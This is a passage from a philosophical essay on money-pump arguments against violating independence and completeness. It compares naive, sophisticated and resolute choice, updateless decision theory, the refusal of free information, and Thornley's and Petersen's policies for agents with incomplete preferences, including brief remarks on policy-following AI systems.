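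A naive agent compares its plans and finds that the best is to decline to pay and then refuse the exchange, so it declines to pay. If the number is 11 or lower, the agent compares its options again, finds that the gamble scores 1.65 and the million only 1, and accepts the exchange, thereby carrying out the plan it originally liked least.

The naive agent has lost no money so far, but the exploiter can take some by changing what the agent starts with. Suppose the agent holds the mixed gamble from the Allais choices. Before the draw, it will pay $9,000 to swap this for a sure $1 million, because the remaining $991,000 scores 0.991 and the mixed gamble scores 0.9901. If the number is 11 or lower, it will pay another $9,000 to swap back. Whichever ticket comes up, the agent ends up at least $9,000 poorer than if it had turned down both offers.

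A sophisticated agent avoids that scheme, because it knows that it would change back and so has no reason to make the first payment. In the original scheme, however, it loses money because of its foresight. It predicts that it would accept the exchange and pays $9,000 to prevent this.

A resolute agent declines to pay, refuses the exchange and keeps its million.

| Chooser | Before the draw | If the number is 11 or lower | Prospect before the draw | REU |
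|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Declines to pay | Accepts the exchange | Mixed gamble | 0.9901 |
| Sophisticated | Pays $9,000 | Gets no offer | $991,000 for certain | 0.991 |
| Resolute | Declines to pay | Refuses the exchange | $1 million for certain | 1 |

The resolute agent is safe whatever the details of this scheme. In any money pump, one possible plan is to refuse every offer. A plan that leads to the same lottery with less money scores lower than refusing, so an agent that ranks whole plans and sticks to the best one never carries out the losing plan. This holds for both maxmin expected utility and REU.

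### What each chooser gives up

Raiffa illustrated the issue in 1968 with an urn containing 89 orange balls and 11 white ones. At 9:00 the agent draws a ball. If it is orange, the agent gets a prize fixed in advance. If it is white, the agent chooses at 9:05 between $1 million and a 10/11 chance of $5 million. Raiffa asked whether the choice after a white ball should depend on the prize for drawing an orange one. He also asked whether an agent that had to announce its choice at 8:55 should announce the same choice it would make at 9:05.

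An agent that answers no to both questions can't make the Allais choices. If the orange prize is $1 million, the agent at 8:55 is choosing between a sure million and the mixed gamble. If the orange prize is nothing, it is choosing between an 11% chance of $1 million and a 10% chance of $5 million. It has to make the same choice in both cases.

The naive agent announces at 8:55 that it will take the million, but at 9:05 it takes the gamble. The resolute agent makes the same announcement and sticks to it at 9:05, but only because the orange balls would have paid $1 million. The sophisticated agent would commit itself to the million at 8:55 if the announcement were binding. If it isn't, the agent doesn't plan on the million, because it knows it will take the gamble at 9:05. In Lotito's terms, this agent gives up "reduction", the principle that an agent should value a plan only for the lottery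 it leads to. It would take the million if a single choice settled the matter, but not if getting it required another choice later.

Hammond's theorem derives independence from separability and the requirement that agents carry out their best plans. The resolute agent meets that requirement but rejects separability, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. An agent can therefore violate independence without being exploitable if it lets what might have happened affect what it does now. The remaining question is whether that is a reasonable way to choose.

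### Risks already borne

In 1989 the economist Mark Machina argued that an agent has consumed the risks it has already run, but that those risks can still matter to its later choices. In the same way, what someone ate for lunch affects what they want for dinner.

Machina's rule is to evaluate the whole original lottery. When the exploiter offers the exchange, the agent knows that tickets 12 to 100 can no longer come up, but it still compares $1 million on all 100 tickets, which scores 1, with the mixed gamble, which scores 0.9901, so it refuses. Lotito considers this substantially equivalent to resolute choice. The agent's behaviour is the same, but Machina's agent doesn't have to overrule its own preferences, because they already take account of the risk it has run.

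His best-known example is a mother with one treat and two children. She doesn't mind which child gets it, but thinks it fairest to toss a coin. The daughter wins. The son then points out that his mother preferred tossing a coin to giving his sister the treat outright, and asks for another toss. If the mother could consider only what can still happen, she would have to agree, and to agree again whenever the loser asked. But she can reasonably refuse because her son has already had his chance.

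Bradley and Stefánsson's *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency* defends preferences like hers by arguing that a chance of getting something can be valuable in itself. On their view, a 50% chance of a treat may be worth more than half as much as the treat, in which case giving each child a 50% chance is better than giving one of them the treat for certain. They explain ambiguity aversion in the same way, as a preference for a known 50% chance over one that might be anything from 0% to 100%.

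However, the mother may be maximizing expected utility if "the daughter gets the treat after a fair toss" and "the daughter gets the treat without a toss" are different outcomes. Bradley and Stefánsson leave open whether to describe the outcomes this finely or to give up the principle that her preference violates. The example also supports the agent with the million less than it first seems to. The mother has a reason to care about the earlier toss because her son had a real chance of winning it, but it is harder to say why the agent should care that tickets 12 to 100 would have paid it $1 million. Machina shows that an agent can consistently take such risks into account, but the example doesn't give every agent a reason to do so.

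### One agent or two?

Bradley and Stefánsson report that most decision theorists think rationality requires sophisticated choice. Edward McClennen challenged this in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990), arguing that resolute agents get better results. A sophisticated Ulysses pays his crew to tie him to the mast before they reach the Sirens. If he is resolute and his will is strong enough, he can save the money, sit at the tiller and ignore the Sirens.

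According to *McClennen on Resolute Choice*, McClennen wanted a plan to be defensible both when someone makes it and when they carry it out. He did not think people should keep to a plan merely because they once made it. The ticket scheme meets his condition in one respect. If the number is 11 or lower, a resolute agent now has $1 million and a sophisticated one has $991,000, so the agent is better off being resolute at this point as well as at the start. But it would do even better if it now accepted the exchange.

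Buchak rejects naive choice as irrational, but in *Risk and Rationality* she defends both sophisticated and resolute choice. In her view, which one is right depends on what an agent is. Sophisticated choice suits the view that an agent is a series of momentary selves. Each self makes its own decisions and can influence later selves only as it might influence other people, by offering rewards, imposing penalties or removing options. Resolute choice suits the view that an agent is a single thing that lasts through time and chooses whole courses of action. Buchak doesn't decide between the two, though she says resolute choice may be best for anyone who thinks a person's successive selves are more closely united than separate people are.

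She denies that the sophisticated agent's payment is irrational. Choosing a dominated plan when a better one is available would be irrational, but she argues that the better plan isn't available to this agent. The earlier self can't make the later self refuse the exchange, and by the time the later self could refuse, the earlier self has already paid.

Buchak compares the situation to a game between two people. The table shows this game for the ticket scheme. Each cell lists the earlier self's score first, then the score of the later self that has learned that the number is 11 or lower.

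| | Later self would refuse the exchange | Later self would accept it |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier self pays $9,000 | 0.991, 0.991 | 0.991, 0.991 |
| Earlier self declines to pay | 1, 1 | 0.9901, 1.65 |

The later self does better by accepting, so the earlier self does better by paying. Both end up with 0.991, although both would have had 1 if the earlier self had declined to pay and the later self had refused the exchange. When two people fail to cooperate in a game like this, the result is usually seen as unfortunate, but neither person is considered irrational. Buchak says the same about the two selves.

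Briggs objects that the better plan is available. The agent can decline to pay and can refuse the exchange, so it can do both, even if it can't choose both at a single moment. Buchak answers that if people could choose entire plans in this sense, they would have no reason to treat their future choices as fixed, and so no reason to be sophisticated choosers. She concedes that anyone who accepts sophisticated choice and considers such losses irrational must reject her theory.

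Her answer shows that the two halves of Briggs's position fit together badly, but it is less convincing as a defence of the agent. The earlier and later selves have the same utilities and the same risk function, unlike two strangers who fail to cooperate because they want different things. The selves disagree only because REU ranks the options differently before and after the draw.

### Six ways to be resolute

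Gustafsson thinks resolute choice seems plausible only until someone spells out how it works. He finds six versions of it in the literature and rejects them all as replies to money-pump arguments.

On the Counter-Preferential Approach, the agent follows its plan although it prefers not to. Gustafsson considers this irrational, because an agent's preferences should already include everything it cares about. A defender may reply that the agent is better off than if it had never adopted the plan, as McClennen's argument suggests. Gustafsson answers that this was a good reason to adopt the plan but isn't a reason to follow it now. Once the number turns out to be 11 or lower, the alternative to keeping the million is a gamble the agent likes better, rather than $991,000.

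On the Revision Approach, the agent changes its preferences when it adopts the plan, so that it no longer wants the gamble. This would protect its money, but Gustafsson counts it as a success for the money-pump argument, because if an agent has to replace its preferences to avoid exploitation, there was probably something wrong with them. He adds that the original scheme did not include the option of changing one's preferences. If we include it, we can also attach a cost to it, and if the cost is high enough, the agent will prefer to pay the exploiter.

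On the Constraint Approach, an agent that has adopted a plan can no longer depart from it. Gustafsson objects that people who have made a plan still seem able to break it, even if they never do. Here too, binding oneself is an extra option that might have drawbacks.

On the Second-Order Approach, the agent still wants the gamble, but its higher-level preference for being steadfast determines its choice. Gustafsson replies that a preference strong enough to do this belongs with the agent's other preferences. That leads to the Fine-Grained Approach, on which the agent distinguishes "$1 million, having kept to the plan" from plain "$1 million". Gustafsson objects that the agent has no reason to care about this difference, because any reasons it had for making the plan no longer apply, and having once made the plan is not itself a reason to act.

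A dislike of being exploited would give the agent no reason to refuse the exchange once it has declined to pay the $9,000, because the exploiter can no longer take its money after that. The agent will therefore accept the exchange, and it knows this at the start. Its dislike could only make it choose the mixed gamble over the $991,000, which it would otherwise prefer.

Under the last version, the Conservative Approach, an agent should follow its plan unless it prefers to depart from it. The agent with the million prefers to depart, so this version doesn't help it, but the version matters for agents with preferential gaps.

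Gustafsson's objections to caring about the plan are the most important, because a defender such as Machina will say that the agent's preferences do take the past into account. To rule this out, Gustafsson must claim that some things are irrational to care about, and he acknowledges that this departs from a purely formal decision theory. Many people will agree with him that the past should no longer matter. But money-pump arguments were appealing because they could show that an agent was irrational by its own standards, whatever those were. If those standards include what might have happened, the argument needs a further premise about what a rational agent may want, and that premise comes close to assuming separability.

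### Systems built to follow a policy

People find it hard to keep resolutions, but a programmer can write a system that follows a fixed policy, which is a rule specifying what to do after each possible observation. The philosopher Michael Bratman conjectures that an unrestricted form of "two-tier" reasoning, which he attributes to McClennen, may suit the design of an AI planner with limited resources. An agent that reasons this way judges its plans by their results and its actions by its plans. For people, Bratman prefers a more limited form, which avoids what the philosopher J. J. C. Smart called rule-worship, or following a rule when breaking it would clearly be better.

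Several of Gustafsson's objections are weaker when applied to such a system. A program that only consults its policy can fairly be described as unable to break its plan, though it may be unrealistic to suppose this of a person. An exploiter could charge the system for adopting a policy only if it reached the system before it had one, and the developers may have installed the policy long before the exploiter arrived. The objection to acting against one's preferences also applies only if the system ranks the options in front of it separately from its policy. Gustafsson understands a preference as a disposition to rank options in one's mind, and a system that ranks only policies has no preferences among those options to act against.

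His point about revising preferences counts against the claim that the original preferences were rational, but it doesn't support the prediction that AI systems will maximize expected utility. A system that refuses the exchange in the ticket scheme may still take a 10/11 chance of $5 million over $1 million when no earlier choice has been made, and take a sure million over the mixed gamble. No utility function over the amounts of money fits both choices. The system is therefore unexploitable without maximizing expected utility, whether we say that it has revised its preferences, overruled them or kept them all along.

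Some problems may remain even with good engineering. A resolute agent needs a starting point from which to judge its policy, and the choice of starting point affects what it does. Suppose two copies of a system are each offered the gamble in exchange for $1 million. One refuses because it would have received $1 million if its number had been above 11, and the other accepts because it would have received nothing in that case. Each copy therefore needs an accurate record of the risks it has run, and someone has to decide how far back the record goes. Developers also can't list every situation in advance. If a system makes a new plan whenever something unforeseen happens, and considers only what can still happen, it becomes a naive chooser at those moments.

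The starting point also affects how different a resolute agent is from an expected-utility maximizer. Suppose an agent with r(p) = p², whose utility equals its dollars, is offered a coin flip between losing $100 and winning $110. The flip's REU is −100 + 0.25 × 210 = −47.5, so the agent turns it down. Now suppose it is offered 200 such flips in sequence. A sophisticated agent knows that it would refuse the last flip however the earlier ones had gone, and by the same reasoning it refuses them all. A resolute agent evaluates the 200 flips together. If it accepts them all, its total winnings have a mean of $1,000 and a standard deviation of about $1,485. The REU of this plan is about $162, compared with zero for refusing every flip. The agent can do even better by refusing some flips once it is far ahead, so it doesn't behave exactly like an expected-utility maximizer with the same utilities,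 which would accept them all. But its best plan accepts many flips that it would refuse if offered alone.

With r(p) = p², REU equals the average of the worse of two independent plays of the same lottery. Over many independent bets, the worse of two totals is usually not much below the average total. So the more of its future bets a resolute agent includes in one plan, the less its risk function affects each of them. Giving up separability protects the agent from exploitation, but it can remove much of the caution that REU was meant to allow. The caution remains when a single choice outweighs all the others, or when the bets tend to go wrong together.

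### The link to updateless decision theory

The essay *On The Independence Axiom* makes the same point about Hammond's theorem and defends resolute choice. Its first version also said that sophisticated choosers are immune to money pumps. Thornley pointed out in a comment that a sophisticated agent that violates independence sometimes pays for something it could have kept for free. The author agreed and added a note that only resolute choice gives full protection.

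The essay connects resolute choice with updateless decision theory, which members of the online forum LessWrong developed from 2009 onwards. An ordinary agent learns something, updates its beliefs, and chooses the best action given what it now knows. An updateless agent instead follows the policy it would have judged best before it learned anything.

A case from the philosopher Derek Parfit shows why this might be worthwhile. A driver finds a traveller stranded in the desert and will take them to town only if they will pay $100 on arrival. The driver is an excellent judge of whether people keep such promises. Once in town, the traveller gains nothing by paying. A traveller who considers only what can still happen won't pay, so the driver leaves them to die. If this traveller values their life at $1 million and foresees the outcome, they would give almost that much for a way to bind themselves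 to pay the $100. An updateless traveller would pay in town without being bound to, so the driver takes them.

This traveller may be a perfect expected-utility maximizer. Separability therefore leaves even agents that satisfy independence worse off, at least when others can predict what they will do. This makes it harder to treat separability as an obvious requirement of rationality.

The essay's author goes further and claims that updateless agents also have reason to violate independence. He cites a 2022 comment in which the AI researcher Scott Garrabrant argued that the standard derivations of utility functions all assume that an agent updates and then stops caring about possibilities that didn't come true. In one of Garrabrant's examples, Alice would like to live in Atlanta and Bob in Boston. There is an 80% chance of an offer that would take them to California, which would suit Bob very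 well. They agree to move to Atlanta if the offer doesn't come, because the arrangement already favors Bob in expectation. If California had never been a possibility, they would have thought it fair to give Boston a chance as well. Like Machina's mother, they think that a possibility that didn't come true should affect what they do now.

Another commenter replied that an updateless agent can still satisfy independence when it chooses its policy. This seems right, because updateless decision theory in its usual form scores each policy by its expected utility. It therefore rejects separability but keeps independence. Garrabrant's couple violate independence because they care about fairness between them, and being updateless only lets them act on that concern without being exploited. The theory thus supports defenders of REU and maxmin in rejecting separability, the premise that matters most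 to them, but it gives no reason to adopt either rule.

### Paying not to know

Sophisticated agents that violate independence face another cost: they sometimes turn down free information. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that an expected-utility maximizer never expects to lose by looking at free evidence before it chooses. Let e stand for the possible results of looking and a for the available actions. If the agent has to choose without looking, it takes the action with the highest average across the results. If it looks, it can take the best action for each result. So

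max over a of Σ p(e) × EU(a | e) ≤ Σ p(e) × max over a of EU(a | e),

where EU(a | e) is the expected utility of the action once the agent has learned e. The right-hand side can't be smaller, because an agent that looks can always take the action it would have taken anyway. The proof assumes that looking costs nothing and doesn't otherwise affect the outcome, and that the agent will update in the standard way and then maximize expected utility.

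For example, suppose an expected utility maximizer can choose between a sure 0.6 units of utility and a bet that pays 1 if a hidden fair coin shows heads and 0 if it shows tails. Without looking at the coin, it takes the 0.6. If it looks, it takes the bet on heads and the sure thing on tails, so its expected utility is 0.8. An REU maximizer with r(p) = p² would also want to look, because looking raises its score from 0.6 to 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.7.

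But the same agent would refuse free information in the Allais case. It has to choose between a sure $1 million and the mixed gamble. If it chooses now, it takes the million, which scores 1. Suppose someone offers to tell it first, for free, whether the ticket number is 11 or lower, which has a probability of 11%. If the number is higher, both options pay $1 million. If the number is 11 or lower, the agent will take the gamble. Accepting the information therefore leaves it with the mixed gamble, which scores 0.9901, so it would pay any amount below $9,900 not to be told.

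Briggs made the refusal look worse by attaching a $9,000 payment to the information. The mixed gamble plus $9,000 still scores less than 1, so the sophisticated agent turns down both the information and the money. Yet it could have accepted both, chosen the million anyway, and ended up with $1,009,000 for certain.

Buchak answers as she does for the other payments: no self of the sophisticated agent can choose the plan that leads to $1,009,000, so the agent does nothing irrational by refusing. In a 2010 article she gave a more direct defence, that evidence can mislead. If the agent listens and its ticket is number 1, the information will lead it to give up $1 million and get nothing. Learning that the number is 11 or lower is much more likely to gain it $4 million, but a cautious agent may give more weight to the smaller chance of harm. Her point explains the refusal well, although an agent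 that can ignore the information doesn't need this protection.

Catrin Campbell-Moore and Bernhard Salow argued in 2020 that if Buchak's kind of caution is rational, avoiding evidence can be commendable even from the point of view of accuracy, and not just for practical reasons. Those who find that unacceptable have a reason to reject her theory that doesn't depend on the threat of exploitation.

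A resolute agent has no reason to refuse the information. If it listens, its possible plans still include taking the million whatever it hears, and this plan scores 1. Free information can only lengthen the list of plans, so the best plan can't get worse. This is the reasoning of Good's proof applied to whole plans instead of separate actions, and it works for any rule that scores each plan by the lottery it leads to.

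### When learning widens a range

Agents with imprecise probabilities can refuse information for a different reason. New information usually narrows an agent's range of probabilities, but sometimes it widens the range no matter what the information turns out to be. Statisticians call this dilation, and White's painted coin is an example.

An urn case from Bradley and Stefánsson shows what it can cost. Someone has divided ten red and ten black balls between two urns, with ten balls in each, in a proportion that the agent doesn't know. A fair coin decides which urn to draw from. If the heads urn has z red balls, the tails urn has 10 − z, so the probability of drawing red is

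1/2 × z/10 + 1/2 × (10 − z)/10 = 1/2

whatever z is. But once the agent knows how the coin landed, the probability is either z/10 or (10 − z)/10, and each of these can be anything from 0 to 1.

Suppose a maxmin agent whose utility equals its dollars holds a bet that pays $100 on red. Before the toss, the bet is worth $50 to it. After the toss but before the draw, a trader will offer $1 for the bet. If the agent knows how the coin landed, the bet's lowest expected payoff is $0, so it will sell. If it doesn't know, it will keep the bet. A sophisticated maxmin agent would therefore pay up to $49 not to learn the result of the toss.

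No single probability function in the agent's set would justify this payment. If the agent believed that both urns had five red balls, the information would be useless to it. If it believed that the heads urn had no red balls, the information would be valuable, because the agent would then sell the bet on heads and keep it on tails. By Good's theorem, learning the result doesn't lower expected utility under any function in the set. The agent pays because its worst case after heads comes from one end of the set and its worst case after tails comes from the other.

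In *Is Ignorance Bliss?* (2008), Joseph Kadane, Mark Schervish and Teddy Seidenfeld proved that maxmin agents may pay to avoid free data, and that agents who follow E-admissibility or maximality may do so too, so switching to a less pessimistic rule for ambiguity doesn't necessarily remove the problem. Resolute choice removes it in this example. A resolute maxmin agent can listen to the result of the toss and still keep its bet, because before the toss that plan was worth $50 and selling was worth $1. But it then has to turn down the trader's dollar even though, for all it knows, the urn has no red balls.

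## Imprecise beliefs and incomplete preferences

A resolute agent that follows REU or maxmin keeps its money by turning down an option it now prefers. An agent with incomplete preferences can often keep its money without acting against its current preferences, because it has no preference between the options when it has to stick to its plan.

### Telling a gap from indifference

Suppose a ticket pays $100 if some event H happens and nothing otherwise, and an agent's probabilities for H range from 0.1 to 0.8. If the agent's utility equals its dollars, the ticket's expected value ranges from $10 to $80. When the agent can have either the ticket or $50, the ticket has the higher expected value under some of the agent's probability functions, and the cash has the higher expected value under others. E-admissibility and maximality therefore permit both choices, and the agent prefers neither option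 to the other.

An agent that gives H a probability of exactly 0.5 also has no preference between the ticket and $50, but it is indifferent, so adding a penny to the cash makes it prefer the cash. The imprecise agent has a preferential gap, so it still has no preference when the cash is $50.01, and would have none at $30 or $79. Its probability functions agree on which option is better only when the cash is below $10 or above $80.

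Gustafsson treats this resistance to small changes as part of what a gap is. If the slightest improvement always settled the choice, a gap would work just like indifference, and completeness would rule out nothing of practical importance. He also denies that an agent has a gap merely because it hasn't yet compared two options. Completeness requires only that the agent be able to compare any two options when needed, just as a calculator can work out sums it doesn't store.

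### Elga's two bets

Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, argues that agents with imprecise beliefs choose badly even when nobody is trying to exploit them. In his example, someone offers the agent bet A and, immediately afterwards, bet B. The agent knows in advance that both offers are coming, cares only about money, and won't learn anything about H in between.

| Bets accepted | If H happens | If H doesn't happen | Expected value, for probabilities from 0.1 to 0.8 |
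|---|---|---|---|
| A only | −$10 | $15 | −$5 to $12.50 |
| B only | $15 | −$10 | −$7.50 to $10 |
| Both | $5 | $5 | $5 |
| Neither | $0 | $0 | $0 |

An expected-utility maximizer accepts A if its probability for H is below 0.6 and B if it is above 0.4, so it always accepts at least one. The imprecise agent may reject both, since each has a negative expected value under some of its probability functions. It can end up with nothing when accepting both bets would have guaranteed it $5.

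Elga's main premise is that no perfectly rational agent would reject both bets. He says he has no further argument for it, and Levi had already accepted the opposite, holding that a rational agent need not rely on the same probability function in two separate decisions. An agent that rejects both bets also doesn't pay for anything it could have kept for free. It only misses a gain, which Gustafsson does not count as a sign of irrationality. Still, rejecting both bets looks like a mistake, and most defenders of imprecise beliefs would like a rule that forbids it.

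Elga thinks there is no good one. A rule could tell the agent to bet according to the midpoint of its range, which is 0.45. The agent would then value the $100 ticket at exactly $45. But if the evidence is too thin to justify a probability of exactly 0.45, it is hard to see how it could justify a price of exactly $45. A good rule would have to leave B optional when it is the only bet on offer, and yet forbid rejecting it after A. Elga considers three ways to do this:

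- Rejecting A could narrow the agent's range to between 0.6 and 0.8, so that it then wants B. But this makes beliefs follow actions. Someone unsure about the weather would become confident of rain by putting on a poncho, and confident of a dry day by putting on a suede jacket.
- The agent could reject A only with a plan to accept B, and then keep to the plan. Elga asks us to compare Sally, who has just rejected A, with Sally in a situation where B is the only bet she ever gets. Her beliefs are the same in both situations, and so is every sum of money she might win or lose. He concludes that rationality can't require her to accept B in one and leave it optional in the other. A bare rule against breaking plans seems to him no better than a rule against breaking mirrors.
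- Each rejection could be rational while the sequence of two is not. Elga replies that this also puts a constraint on Sally in one situation that is missing in the other.

Two years later, Elga (2012) withdrew part of the argument in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, conceding that maxmin expected utility escapes it. He credits the point to Teddy Seidenfeld and to Nils-Eric Sahlin and Paul Weirich. A maxmin agent would reject either bet on its own. But if it has accepted A, adding B replaces a lowest expected value of −$5 with a sure $5, so it will accept B. If it has rejected A, it will also reject B. An agent that foresees this when deciding on A is choosing between $5 and nothing, so it accepts both bets. This defends imprecise beliefs against the argument, but not incomplete preferences, because maxmin ranks every pair of options.

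Elga also reports a correction from Sarah Moss that makes the midpoint rule look worse. He had assumed that agents who follow the rule bet as if they had exact probabilities, and she found a counterexample. Such a case is easy to construct. Suppose one of three horses must win, and the agent's set contains three probability functions, each of which gives a different horse a probability of 0.8 and the other two 0.1 each. The midpoint for every horse is 0.45, so an agent that judges each ticket separately would pay up to $45 for a ticket that returns $100 if its horse wins. It would therefore pay up to $135 for all three tickets, which are certain to return $100 in total.

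Other critics reject Elga's conclusion outright. *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?* (Bradley and Steele 2014) argues that someone with imprecise probabilities can make reasonable sequences of decisions. Chandler's *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp* holds that Elga hasn't established what he claims for his principle about sequences of bets. The planning rule deserves a second look because Elga's case against it assumes separability, which here means that an offer Sally has already turned down can't matter to what she does next.

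### A scheme that permits a loss

In 1997, the philosopher Ruth Chang suggested a money pump for agents with preference gaps. In a version with the $100 ticket, the agent starts with $50. A trader offers to swap the ticket for the cash and, if the agent agrees, then offers to buy the ticket back for $45. The agent has no preference between the ticket and either amount of cash, so it may accept both trades. It would then have $45 when it could have kept $50.

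However, the agent's preferences don't require it to accept. It could decline either offer and lose nothing. Gustafsson therefore calls the scheme non-forcing and thinks it a poor way to make money. If the agent stops after the first swap, the trader has merely sold a ticket for $50, which may turn out to be a bad deal for the trader.

### Thornley's policy

Thornley argues that an agent can rule out even the possibility of this loss by following a policy of never choosing an option it likes less than one it has already turned down. An agent that has given up $50 for the ticket will then refuse to sell the ticket for $45. The policy also applies to Elga's bets. By rejecting A, the agent turns down the plan of accepting both bets, which was worth a sure $5. Rejecting B as well would leave it with nothing, so it accepts B.

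A policy like this would be unattractive if the agent sometimes had to act against its own preferences to follow it. Thornley offers a proof that it never does, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows the offers in advance and it can predict its own later choices. Suppose the agent has turned down A and now has to choose between B and C. The policy conflicts with the agent's preferences only if the agent prefers B to C but the policy rules out B because the agent prefers A to B. By transitivity, the agent then also prefers A to C, so both remaining options are worse than A. It would have foreseen this and taken A, so it never gets into this position. The same reasoning works for longer sequences with more options.

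*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen 2023) develops the idea into a set of theorems. Under Petersen's rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, an agent follows a plan only if it prefers no other available plan and preferred no other plan at an earlier stage. Petersen calls an agent invulnerable if its preferences neither force nor allow it to accept a sure loss or pass up a sure gain. Agents that follow the rule are invulnerable even when chance events occur between their choices. Ordinary sophisticated choice doesn't guarantee this, because an agent that compares only its current options can end up with a plan it liked less at the start. The theorems require only that preferences contain no cycle that includes a strict preference, which is a weaker condition than full transitivity.

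Petersen's proofs assume the agent has exact probabilities, so its preferences are incomplete because of what it values, as when someone can't rank a Fabergé egg against a long-lost wedding album. A short argument extends the main point to agents whose preferences are incomplete because their beliefs are imprecise. Suppose such an agent follows a plan that was permissible under maximality, and then learns that some event E has happened. If it now preferred a different continuation, that continuation would have a higher expected utility under every updated probability function in its set. But then the plan "switch if E happens, otherwise carry on" would have had a higher expected utility under every function at the start, as long as each gave E some chance, so the original plan wouldn't have been permissible. The agent may therefore lose its reason to carry on with the plan when it learns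 something, but it never comes to prefer departing from it. The argument works because an agent that ranks options only by unanimity satisfies independence.

### Gustafsson's attempt to force the loss

Gustafsson tries to turn the permitted loss into a required one. He starts with the agent that swaps $50 for the ticket and then the ticket for $45. He holds that this sequence is irrational, and that if the agent's beliefs and preferences are in order, one of the choices in it must be irrational too. By separability, it can't be the second choice, since the agent then has no preference between $45 and the ticket, so it must be the first. He adds that whether a choice is rational can't depend on what the agent does later. Swapping the $50 for the ticket is therefore irrational even if the agent then keeps the ticket.

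This leads to a rule of precaution: an agent should take what it can have now if continuing might leave it with a worse version of the same thing and couldn't leave it with anything it prefers. An agent that follows this rule keeps the $50 in Chang's scheme and so is protected. But the rule also makes possible what Gustafsson calls the Precaution Money Pump. Adapted to the ticket, this scheme consists of four offers to an agent that holds $50, and accepting any of them ends the process.

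| Offer | What the agent has if it accepts |
|---|---|
| 1. Pay $1 to make the trader leave | $49 |
| 2. Pay $2 to make the trader leave | $48 |
| 3. Swap the $50 for the ticket | The ticket |
| 4. Swap the $50 for the ticket and pay a $1 fee | The ticket minus $1 |

An agent that refuses all four offers keeps its $50. But suppose it reasons backward. At the fourth offer, it might accept or refuse, since it has no preference between $50 and the ticket minus $1. Refusing the third offer could therefore leave it with the ticket minus $1, which is worse than the ticket, and couldn't leave it with anything it prefers to the ticket. So it would take the ticket. The second offer is then a choice between $48 and the ticket, and again it might choose either. Refusing the first offer could therefore leave it with $48, which is worse than $49, or with the ticket, which it doesn't prefer to $49. So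 it pays the $1 as a precaution. If small changes in money don't close the gaps in its preferences, Gustafsson can chain such schemes together until the agent pays a large sum at the start.

He needs the premises behind the precaution and most of the premises in his argument for independence, including separability and the principle that one possible case of forced irrationality is enough. He also assumes that gaps are symmetrical, so that if making one option slightly worse doesn't settle the choice, making the other slightly worse needn't settle it either. The ticket and the cash meet this condition.

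Under Thornley's policy, an agent that has refused the ticket at the third offer won't take the ticket minus $1 at the fourth, so it will keep its $50. Similarly, an agent that has refused $49 won't take $48. If the agent goes on at the start, it can therefore end up only with the ticket or $50. Neither is worse than $49 and one is better, so the agent has no reason to pay as a precaution, and it refuses.

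### Does the policy break separability?

At the fourth offer, an agent with no history could take either the $50 or the ticket minus $1, but an agent that follows the policy has to keep the $50 because of something it refused earlier. If rationality requires the policy, separability is false. Gustafsson can't see what would be irrational about taking the ticket minus $1. The agent had ruled out that plan only because the ticket without the fee was better, and that option is no longer available. Elga raises much the same objection by comparing the two Sallys.

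But the policy doesn't have to be a requirement. Gustafsson accepts that an agent can, without violating separability, keep to its plans wherever it doesn't prefer to depart from them. An agent with a preferential gap between two options still has to choose one. If it may decide by tossing a coin, it may also decide by looking back at what it has turned down, which has the advantage of preventing losses. Resolute REU agents can't use this defence, because at the critical moment they do prefer to depart from their plans.

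Gustafsson's remaining argument is that the agent should take the precaution even if it is certain that it will follow the policy, because none of his premises depends on what the agent believes about its later choices. This is the least convincing part of his case, because an agent that knows it will refuse $48 would be paying a dollar to avoid a danger it knows doesn't exist. The premises that lead to this conclusion look more doubtful than the agent's preferences. Even if he is right about rationality, a machine that reliably follows the policy, and knows that it does, will keep its money.

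### Acting as if preferences were complete

In a discussion of Petersen's article, the alignment researcher John Wentworth objected that the agent keeps its money only because it picks one of several permissible plans at the start and then behaves as if it had complete preferences that favoured that plan.

An agent that applies E-admissibility to whole plans acts like an expected-utility maximizer within any sequence of choices it has foreseen, because every plan it may follow maximizes expected utility under at least one function in its set. If it accepts only A in Elga's case, it acts like a maximizer whose probability for H is below 0.4. If it accepts both bets, it acts like one whose probability is between 0.4 and 0.6. Maximality can also permit an option that no function in the set ranks highest, such as the sure prize in the urn example.

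Petersen answers that an agent may do one thing even though its preferences would have allowed another. Suppose a mule can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once it starts walking towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but it could just as well have gone to the water, and next time it may. That seems right about the mule's preferences, but Wentworth cares more about behaviour, and someone who watches an agent carry out a single long plan may never see a choice that shows it could have acted differently.

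The worry grows when the agent meets offers it didn't foresee. Suppose it owns the ticket and refuses a surprise offer of $40. The policy then stops it from selling for less than $40. If it later refuses $70, it won't sell for less than $70. Its beliefs about H haven't changed, but it now reliably keeps the ticket when offered $60, as if it preferred the ticket. Petersen calls this effect trammelling and proves limits on it. If the surprises bring no new outcomes, trammelling doesn't happen. If they do, and the outcomes fall into groups where all outcomes are comparable within a group but none are comparable across groups, the agent's choice between the best members of different groups always remains open.

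Those limits apply to an agent that can rank any two eggs and any two albums but never an egg against an album. They don't cover gaps in preference that come from ranges of probability. The agent ranks $5 below both $50 and the ticket but can't rank $50 against the ticket, so its options don't divide into separate groups. Petersen's results don't rule out a long run of refusals raising this agent's lowest selling price to almost $80.

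### Agents the policy doesn't protect

Thornley's reply doesn't help REU and maxmin agents, because their preferences are complete. The agent with the million strictly prefers the gamble at the moment it has to refuse it.

An agent with some gaps in its preferences can still be vulnerable to money pumps. Thornley suggests that if the money pump for completeness fails, the pumps for the other axioms fail too, because Gustafsson's arguments for them assume completeness. That is correct for the forms of transitivity and independence that the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem uses. But Gustafsson also defends a weaker form of independence, which forbids only outright reversals of preference. He doesn't list completeness among his premises for it, and his argument against cyclic preferences doesn't use completeness either.

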